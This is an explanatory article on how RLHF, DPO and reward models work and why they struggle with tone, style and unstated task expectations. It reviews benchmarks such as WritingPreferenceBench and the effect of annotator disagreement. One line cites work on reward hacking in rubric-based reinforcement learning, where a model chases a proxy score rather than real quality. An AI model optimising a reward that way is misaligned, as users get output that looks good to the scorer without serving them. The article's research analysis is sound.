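# The limits of RLHF and preference modelling for tone, style and task-specific expectations

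## How preference training works and where it has succeeded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pieces of text. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which response people will pick. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used it or close variants for their models.

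RLHF has worked best where people agree fairly easily on quality. It has had more trouble with tone, style and the unstated demands of a particular job. This is despite being developed for goals that people can recognise but not easily write down, which seems to describe good prose. Much of the trouble arises because the procedure keeps only some of the information in each human choice.

### From a choice to a score

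After its initial training on huge amounts of web text, a language model does little but continue the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example from Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then went on to write about Jeb Bush, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of requests with good answers, so that it already answers questions when preference training begins.

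For each prompt, developers sample two or more responses. An annotator, someone paid or asked to compare responses, marks one of two as better, and the two responses with that mark form a preference pair. Some projects give annotators a finer scale, with eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers usually reduce the rating to A or B before training the reward model. This discards the strength of the annotator's preference, and the reasons for it were never recorded. Developers collect choices because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. A choice records only which response the annotator judged better, so both responses in a pair may be wrong, or both excellent.

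The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole response into one number, which makes it a scalar reward model. To connect these numbers with human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

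Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so scores of 9 and 8 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

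Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other and rises to 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Suppose 73 of every 100 annotators choose the plainer of two letters. The average loss is then lowest when the plain letter scores one point higher. The only effect of the 27 who chose the other letter is to make this gap smaller, which has large consequences where readers disagree.

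### Training the language model on the score

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The early language-model projects mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Left to itself this process would push the policy towards whatever text happens to score well, sensible or not, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

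R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces that response, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have produced it. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat trustworthy.

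Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known formula that gives the best possible policy for any reward and any β. Rearranging it expresses the reward as β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the difference can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on preference pairs then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, without reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, direct preference optimisation (DPO) beat human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO did so 57% of the time. Human judges preferred the DPO summary to PPO's in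 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers told it to consider concision. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step, but it learns from the same pairs under the same formula, so a DPO model also lacks anything the pairs fail to record.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler still and leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, got their best results this way from a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The system has to generate N responses for every one it returns, and Rafailov and colleagues saw the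 gains level off at 128 samples on their dialogue task. Selecting the highest-scoring response also makes the output drift from what the model would normally produce. Researchers commonly estimate the size of this drift as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for N = 4 and 3.9 for N = 128, though *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a case in which the gap between this estimate and the true figure has no upper limit. Best-of-N also can't provide the voice a reader wants if none of the N responses has it.

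### The early successes

Some of the first RLHF experiments on language models were about style. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used very little data to train a model to continue passages in a more positive mood or with more physical description. Both styles are easy to name and it is clear what more of each means, and an annotator can tell at a glance which of two passages is more cheerful. The project's summarisation models did worse. They became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying sentences from the source, and the annotators liked this more than the researchers did.

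Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, treated that mismatch as a management problem. They gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. They also defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will read only the summary. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) written by the person who posted it. The annotators produced 64,832 comparisons, which are public.

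Annotators preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of this advantage came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries within the limit, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of its comparisons after a correction for length. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

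The researchers also tested what their reward model had learned. Even in this favourable setting, it was better on who did what than on concision. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When annotators made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. It did worse when the improvements made the summary shorter, scoring the better version higher in 62.6% of cases, against 76.4% for people.

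Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to almost anything a customer might ask. The resulting models, InstructGPT, were the direct predecessors of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote or helped to write demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000 more. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. The final reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

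Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the source text, the rate of invented information was 21% for InstructGPT, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

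Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned only the habits of 40 people. Annotators who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. The training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator's choice did. This is good evidence against narrow overfitting but weaker evidence about readers in general. The new annotators came from the same vendors, and the researchers called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts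 where people disagree.

### What has joined human choices since

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, is a well-documented example. According to Lambert, the institute trained it first on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. That last stage is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program checks mathematics answers against known solutions and runs tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this stage central to training its reasoning model R1, and brought preference-based reward models back in a final round to improve general behaviour. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distilling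 them into one. In this process, a single student model writes text and learns from the specialists' judgements of it. Language models also make many of the comparisons that annotators once made, although nobody outside the leading companies knows the proportions.

Tone still has no automatic checker. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. A test suite can establish that a sorting function works, but not that a letter of condolence is kind. For work like the letter, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a language model scores each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics as a third kind of reward, alongside human feedback and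 verifiable rewards. A rubric makes the standard readable, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the score is still a proxy for quality.

### Why summaries and instructions suited the method

In the two OpenAI projects, much of the agreement about what made a good output existed before the reward model did. The summarisation team wrote the criterion and trained annotators to apply it. Errors were easy to find because anyone could compare the summary with the post and see, for example, that it named the wrong person as the cheater. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that "deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward", and warned that tasks on which people disagree about correct behaviour would need much more care.

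InstructGPT's prompts were varied, with open-ended generation making up 45.6% of them and brainstorming another 11.2%. This mix suggests that preference training had already succeeded at creative work, but the 85% win rate over GPT-3 is weak evidence of how well the reward model ranks one competent story against another, because GPT-3 often missed the task altogether. One published example asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story, so an annotator needed no literary taste to choose between them.

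Preference comparisons now usually involve two competent responses. In February 2025, Lambert asked two leading chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote regular rhymed couplets, and the other wrote looser verse with a joke about three-second memories. Both poems kept to the subject and scanned well enough. Lambert asks which is better. Unlike a question about who the president is, which Lambert uses for comparison, this one has no correct answer to look up. Experiments on writing matched for correctness test reward models on this kind of choice.

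### Tone, style and what a task expects

Lambert uses "style" for the whole manner of a response, but for judging reward models it helps to separate three things. **Tone** is the attitude a text takes towards its reader, such as warm, brisk, deferential or amused. **Style** is the pattern of choices in the writing, such as vocabulary, sentence length, rhythm, figures of speech and layout. A style recognisable as one person's is called a voice. **Task-specific expectations** are what a piece of writing must do to serve its purpose in its setting, including everything the person asking took for granted and left out of the prompt.

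A manager might type, "Tell my team the launch is moving from Thursday to Monday because of the payment bug." This request has at least three acceptable answers.

- "Launch is now Monday. The payment bug isn't fixed."
- "Hi everyone, I know how hard you've all worked to make Thursday, so I'm sorry to say that we need until Monday. The payment bug is still there, and I'd rather we launched with it fixed."
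- "LAUNCH DATE CHANGE. Old date: Thursday. New date: Monday. Cause: payment bug, still open."

All of them are accurate and usable. The apologetic message differs from the curt one mainly in tone, and the labelled notice differs from both in style. The best choice depends on facts that are not in the prompt. A team that has worked three weekends in a row may read the curt version as an insult. A company that posts such changes to a channel of four hundred people may want the labelled one, and may have a house rule against capitals. An annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess, and that guess becomes a recorded preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own data had this problem, since their annotators could not see where a response would end up or who would read it.

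Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is a serious part of training. RLHF had an early reputation as mere "style transfer", and Lambert thinks the phrase misled people by making style sound trivial and by hiding how much a change in style can improve a model's usefulness. How a text presents information affects what a reader learns from it, which is why a familiar history can become a bestseller again when it is retold. Lambert attributes the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 models on Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous responses, to a personality that people found more succinct and more fun.

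There is also a technical reason to expect preference training to affect style. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model to predict the next token of a given text. Preference training uses pairs of whole responses, with one marked as better, so the training data includes a bad example as well as a good one. Warmth or dryness is usually a property of a whole response rather than a single word, so a signal about the whole response is better suited to changing it.

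Lambert compares two versions of Tülu 3 that were asked what RLHF is. The version trained only on example answers gave four paragraphs of plain prose. The version that had also gone through DPO gave much the same information at greater length, with bold labels, numbered lists of methods and challenges, and a bulleted list of applications. Lambert attributes the length to annotators, who tend to find longer answers more thorough when judging quickly, and to training, which fits the model to their average preference. The comparison supports the claim that preference training has a strong effect on style. However, the resulting style reflected the average annotator's preference, and readers who preferred the four plain paragraphs had no way to express that.

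## What reward models can judge once errors are removed

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs it was not trained on, and many of those pairs have a right answer. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of this kind, contains pairs on chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that some RewardBench pairs compare working code with buggy code, and that others depend on whether a request should have been refused. A reward model can do well on such pairs by identifying the faulty response. To test whether it can also distinguish lively writing from dull writing, developers need pairs in which neither response has much wrong with it.

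In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of this kind, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Most of the reward models they tested did little better than guessing. One scored 81.8%, but a later run of the same model puts that figure in serious doubt.

### Building the pairs

Two creative-writing instructors drafted outlines for 51 kinds of writing in eight genres: fiction, non-fiction, poetry, scripts, role-play, internet humour, promotional writing, and functional documents such as cover letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors revised over an average of three to five rounds. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's dead refrigerator, now a storage cabinet, with an old shopping list still on its door, and another was for a short story about someone who goes to confront a noisy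 upstairs neighbour and learns what the noise is. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt.

An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had grammar that impeded understanding, factual inconsistencies or clear breaches of the prompt. Eleven annotators scored the rest, four in English and seven in Chinese. All had passed a test in criticising texts and completed eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples. They gave a 3 to writing that was creative and fit to publish, a 2 to competent but predictable work, a 1 to text that followed a template, and a 0 to anything unusable.

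A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the choice. The agreement rule can exclude only pairs to which some annotators gave equal scores, because when three people each favour one of two texts, at least two must agree. The required score gap is more selective, and it leaves pairs with clear differences in quality. Chosen English responses averaged 2.9 and rejected ones 1.6, so annotators typically judged the chosen response publishable and the rejected one somewhere between competent and formulaic.

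### The scores

Ying and colleagues ran seven reward models and 14 LLM judges on the pairs. Four of the reward models are scalar. The other three are generative models from the RM-R1 series, which write out their reasoning before they name the better response.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
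| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% over both languages and the LLM judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The judges' scores varied widely. In English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning, scored 48.1%. Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written some of the responses being judged, and nobody has checked whether that helped them.

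Ying and colleagues describe the scalar models' average accuracy as indistinguishable from chance, which is fair for the group but not for every model in it. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 19 out of 20 trials. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far outside that range.

The table also contains a mistake. AceMath-7B, a reward model made for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres. Someone probably copied a row, in which case at least one of the two models has no known English result. Leaving out one copy raises the scalar average only to 53.5%, so the main finding still holds. The claim that larger models do no better is weakened more, because Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is the only large scalar model in the study.

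### The model that scored 81.8%

The 81.8% accuracy that the abstract reports for generative reward models in general is one model's score in one language. The 14B model from the same series did about as well in English as the scalar RM-Mistral-7B, and the remaining generative model did worse.

Ying and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that judging subjective quality may require reasoning in words before giving a verdict. Across their 14 LLM judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was a negligible 0.08.

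An independent run gives a much lower score for the top model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on WritingPreferenceBench and compared it with two of the RM-R1 models. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8%, which is 22 points below its original result, while RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scored 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%. A general difference in procedure should have changed both scores. The new system, which writes criteria for each prompt and then judges by them, scored highest, at 63.2%.

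Other details also cast doubt on the 81.8%. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists a score of 57.1% for what appears to be the same model on a separate set of human preference votes. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues put the top bilingual reward model at 62.5%, which is the 14B model's figure and makes no sense if a smaller one had reached 81.8% and 73.3%. The other reward models' scores on English scripts all fit a set of 23 pairs, such as 12 right (52.2%) or 15 (65.2%). RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% falls between 19 right (82.6%) and 20 (87.0%), so it can't come from a single run on 23 pairs, although it could be an average of several.

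The order of the responses might explain part of the gap. Ying and colleagues do not report swapping the two responses to check for a bias towards the first or the second. Xu and colleagues did swap them on other benchmarks, and the score of one generative reward model, RRM-7B, went from 29.6% to 75.8% on an instruction-following test. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score never changed by more than 11.9 points in those checks, so order alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 22 points. Until someone reproduces the higher score, about 60% is a safer estimate of what generative reward models achieve on these pairs, which is somewhat better than most of the scalar models but no better than the best of them.

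### Newer judges on the same pairs

Judges tested in 2026 performed much like earlier ones. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, sampled 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench and showed each pair to eight judges in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, Kimi-K2.6 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%. With so few pairs, chance can move a score by about six points either way, so the ranking of the judges is unreliable. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57% and helped none of the others.

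The results of swapping the order of the responses are more informative than the averages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of the pairs after the swap, which means it picked the response in the same position both times. A reversed pair counts as half right, so the judge's overall score of 58% implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it gave the same answer twice. Kimi-K2.6 reversed only 11% of its verdicts, but it agreed with the annotators on just 57% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same.

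These failings call for different treatment. Someone using DeepSeek-V4-Flash could ask twice and discard contradictory verdicts, but would then have no answer for most pairs. That would do almost nothing for Kimi-K2.6, whose preferences are fairly stable but don't match the annotators'. The distinction matters more when the verdicts are used for training, because training can exploit a stable bias much more easily than a random one.

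### Swings between genres

Ying and colleagues were most worried by how much a model's accuracy varied between genres. On Chinese poetry, for example, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8%. These scores are equal to 2 and 9 out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of 1/11. Ying and colleagues say every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but Chinese poetry and Chinese scripts seem to have only 11 each. Random guessing would get two or fewer right out of 11 about 3% of the time, and nine or more equally often. Across 21 models, it would produce one or two results that extreme.

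The results on English scripts are harder to dismiss as chance. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and three got only 4 of the 23 pairs right. Random guessing would get 4 or fewer right about once in 770 tries. But all the judges read the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have misled all of them.

The English fiction scores are consistent with a sample of about 320 pairs, which is enough to take the differences seriously. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 71.0% and DeepSeek-R1 40.8%. A judge choosing at random would score about 50%, so DeepSeek-R1 must be responding to something in the writing that the annotators marked down. It may be rewarding the grandiose statements and overly ornate sentences that the scoring guide told annotators to look out for, but this is only a guess, as nobody has examined the stories involved.

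### What the screening left in

Although Ying and colleagues describe the responses as matched for length, their appendix gives an average of 1,450 words for chosen English texts and 840 for rejected ones. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because a minority of very long texts raises the average for the chosen group. The gap is smaller in Chinese, with averages of 1,874 and 1,458. A reward model that favours longer text would probably have benefited from these differences.

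Some errors probably survived the automatic filter as well. The scoring guide lets annotators give a 1 to a response in the wrong language or with awkward word choices, and requires them to check word counts and, in non-fiction, the accuracy of facts and quotations. Many prompts contain requirements that a machine could verify. One asks for a graduation speech of at least 600 words, with two specific stories and a named signature at the end. The filter removed only clear breaches, so a speech might have scored low for missing such requirements as much as for its prose.

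The two remaining cues, length and missed requirements, should make the test easier, because a reward model could gain points from either one without being able to judge style. Most of the models still scored near 50%, so the low scores are fairly solid evidence of weakness. A score of around 60% is harder to interpret, since some of it may come from these cues.

Ying and colleagues also do not report how often a new group of readers would choose the same responses, although they measured agreement between annotators during training. The English labels reflect the taste of four people. A model that scores 60% would be doing badly if other good readers agreed with those four on 90% of pairs, but it would be about halfway from guessing to human performance if they agreed on 70%.

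### The comparison with RewardBench

Ying and colleagues compare their 52.7% with accuracies of about 95% on RewardBench and describe a fall of 42 points. But the two tests differ in prompts and lengths, and nothing shows that their pairs would be equally hard if both tests were about errors. RewardBench was also becoming a poor guide to which reward models were useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF.

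Models scored about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses new prompts collected from people. Scores on the new test also closely tracked performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the test has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. In every section except ties, a reward model has to find the one good response among four, so random guessing would score 25%.

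A fairer comparison runs the same reward models on both types of question. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with seven scalar models. Its subjective data consists of 10,794 English conversations from Arena in which users asked for something creative or practical that needed no technical accuracy. It leaves out cases where the user called both responses bad. Two annotators checked 50 of the remaining conversations and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. So these pairs, too, are mostly free of serious faults, but the judgements come from ordinary users with everyday requests.

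The seven models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but all scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on the subjective questions. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 were within 0.2 points of each other on the subjective questions.

The format explains part of this narrowing, because a choice between two responses leaves less room above guessing than a choice among four. If guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, scores range from roughly 45 to 79 on RewardBench 2 and 20 to 37 on the subjective questions, so the spread still halves. The same model came top on both tests, which suggests RewardBench 2 is some guide to subjective quality, but large differences between models on it become small ones on the subjective questions.

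### Whether disagreement sets a ceiling

None of the seven models averaged 70% on the subjective questions. Jia and colleagues think this is because people disagree with one another, and they cite earlier work on other datasets in which people agreed on 70% to 80% of comparisons. An ordinary reward model receives the prompt and the two responses but no information about the voter. If 70 of every 100 users would choose the chattier of two answers, the model can do no better than pick the chattier one every time, and it will be wrong about the other 30 users however well it recognises chattiness.

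The argument is sound, but the ceiling could be higher than the agreement rate. With the same 70:30 split, two users chosen at random both pick the chatty answer 49% of the time and both pick the other one 9% of the time. They therefore agree 58% of the time, while the model is right 70% of the time. If people agree on 70% to 80% of comparisons and every pair of answers divides them in the same proportion, a model that always picked the majority's choice would score between 82% and 89%. If people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, its score would equal the agreement rate. Jia and colleagues had only one user's vote for each conversation, so they could not measure agreement on their own data. The best model's 68.7% may be close to the ceiling or 20 points below it.

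Disagreement between readers is a less convincing explanation for the results on WritingPreferenceBench, because the benchmark only included pairs in which annotators' scores for the two texts differed by at least one point. This should have removed many of the pairs that divide readers.

### Telling the model what the reader wants

If a reward model fails because it lacks information about the reader's taste, supplying that information should improve its judgments. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this by putting the taste into the prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each request, varying them in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety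 workshop.

On the writing tasks, five scalar reward models matched response to prompt in 62% to 68% of pairs. This is better than the usual result on WritingPreferenceBench, but the models were still wrong about one time in three, even though the prompt contained the clue to the right answer. Zhou and Li used Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, as a generative reward model in four ways, and it got between 33% and 62%. The lowest figure came from scoring each response separately and counting ties as errors.

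So the scalar models do better here, the reverse of the ranking that Ying and colleagues reported. The RM-R1 models were specially trained as reward models, unlike Qwen2.5-7B, so training may matter more than whether a model writes out its reasoning. The differences between the machine-made styles are also broader than those between two good stories, and may be easier for a scalar score to capture.

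Jia and colleagues went further and trained a reward model to take written criteria as an input. They showed GPT-4o a prompt with two responses and had it suggest criteria that a person who preferred response A might care about, then did the same for response B. Each conversation thus gave two training examples with opposite answers, because the correct choice is the response that the given criteria were written for.

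Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 95% on new topics and new kinds of criteria, including tests that removed, added or replaced some criteria. GPT-4.1, prompted with the same criteria, averaged about 84%. The same small model, fine-tuned on the users' votes without any criteria, reached only 65% on new topics.

The model's design also mattered. The successful version took both responses together and chose between them, while a version that scored each response separately, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, reached only 71%. Jia and colleagues point out that a wish such as "more detailed" makes sense only as a comparison, which a model can't make when it is given one response at a time.

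The 95% overstates how well the model would do with real users. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so they describe how the two differ. The reward model's task is therefore close to matching a description with a text. Nobody asked the voters for their reasons, and a person who types a preference in advance might mention nothing that separates the two responses. The experiment does show that a reward model can follow a stated taste, including an unpopular one. The trained model did equally well when the criteria favoured the response the user had rejected, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 95% to 83% on new topics.

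Jia and colleagues then used their model to rank 12 chatbots on 522 everyday questions. DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last when the criteria favoured in-depth analysis. When the criteria favoured concise answers, the two swapped places and most of the ranking reversed. An ordinary scalar reward model, which used no criteria, also put DeepSeek-R1 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. A reader who likes short answers and followed that ranking would have chosen the chatbot that came last for concise answers.

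## How one reward averages readers who disagree

Developers usually train a reward model on many annotators' pooled choices without identifying who made each one. People who like short answers and people who like long ones therefore contribute to the same score. When their choices conflict, Bradley–Terry training combines them using the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

### What annotators disagree about

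Public preference datasets often give one verdict per pair of responses, even when several people judged it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or significant. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators separately scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper derives preferences from the differences. Nvidia's original release had only about 10,000 of these pairs because it left out those with high disagreement.

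Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The two datasets recorded preferences differently, so the gap between these rates may not mean much. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

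The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes. One pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the other causes involved refusals, which were common only in MultiPref. In a typical disagreement over verbosity, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. In a disagreement over aesthetic taste, they split over two recipes for refried beans written in the style of "Jabberwocky". An underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, and one response described itself as a database while the other printed a command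 prompt.

These percentages come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, and the researchers agreed only moderately about what caused each disagreement, so the order of the rows is approximate. Errors contributed to no more than a quarter of the disagreements. Most of the time, annotators wanted different things or had read the request differently, but standard training still treats the outvoted label as noise.

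### Scores for divided pairs

A reward model could reflect a split among annotators by giving both responses nearly the same score. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and ran them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority's choice, and by 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. For pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for ties.

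Bradley–Terry reward models also failed to distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. An LLM judge did no better, naming a winner on MultiPref in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. Choosing a winner when annotators disagree can penalise a model for handling ambiguity well. The researchers found six cases in the WildBench benchmark where one model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge marked that model down in five of them.

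### The voting rule inside the loss

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single set of scores lies behind everyone's choices. If people have different tastes there may be no such set, and training settles for the closest fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this fit ranks responses by Borda count, a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses:

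B(y) = average over the other responses z of P(y preferred to z)

By the theorem, any two responses y and z to the same prompt satisfy r(y) > r(z) exactly when B(y) > B(z). This assumes unlimited data, comparisons of response pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, so the slope with respect to r(y) is zero. Writing out that slope gives

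Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

where both sums run over all responses z, and y against itself counts as half a win. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for y, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Training therefore makes each response's average win rate come out right. Because the left side rises with r(y), a response with a higher score must have a higher average win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

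The equation only constrains averages, so the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. Suppose a company has three drafts of a standard reply to customers: terse, medium and chatty. Of its readers, 55% rank terse over medium over chatty, and 45% rank medium over chatty over terse.

| Draft | Preferred to terse | Preferred to medium | Preferred to chatty | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
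| Terse | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Chatty | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

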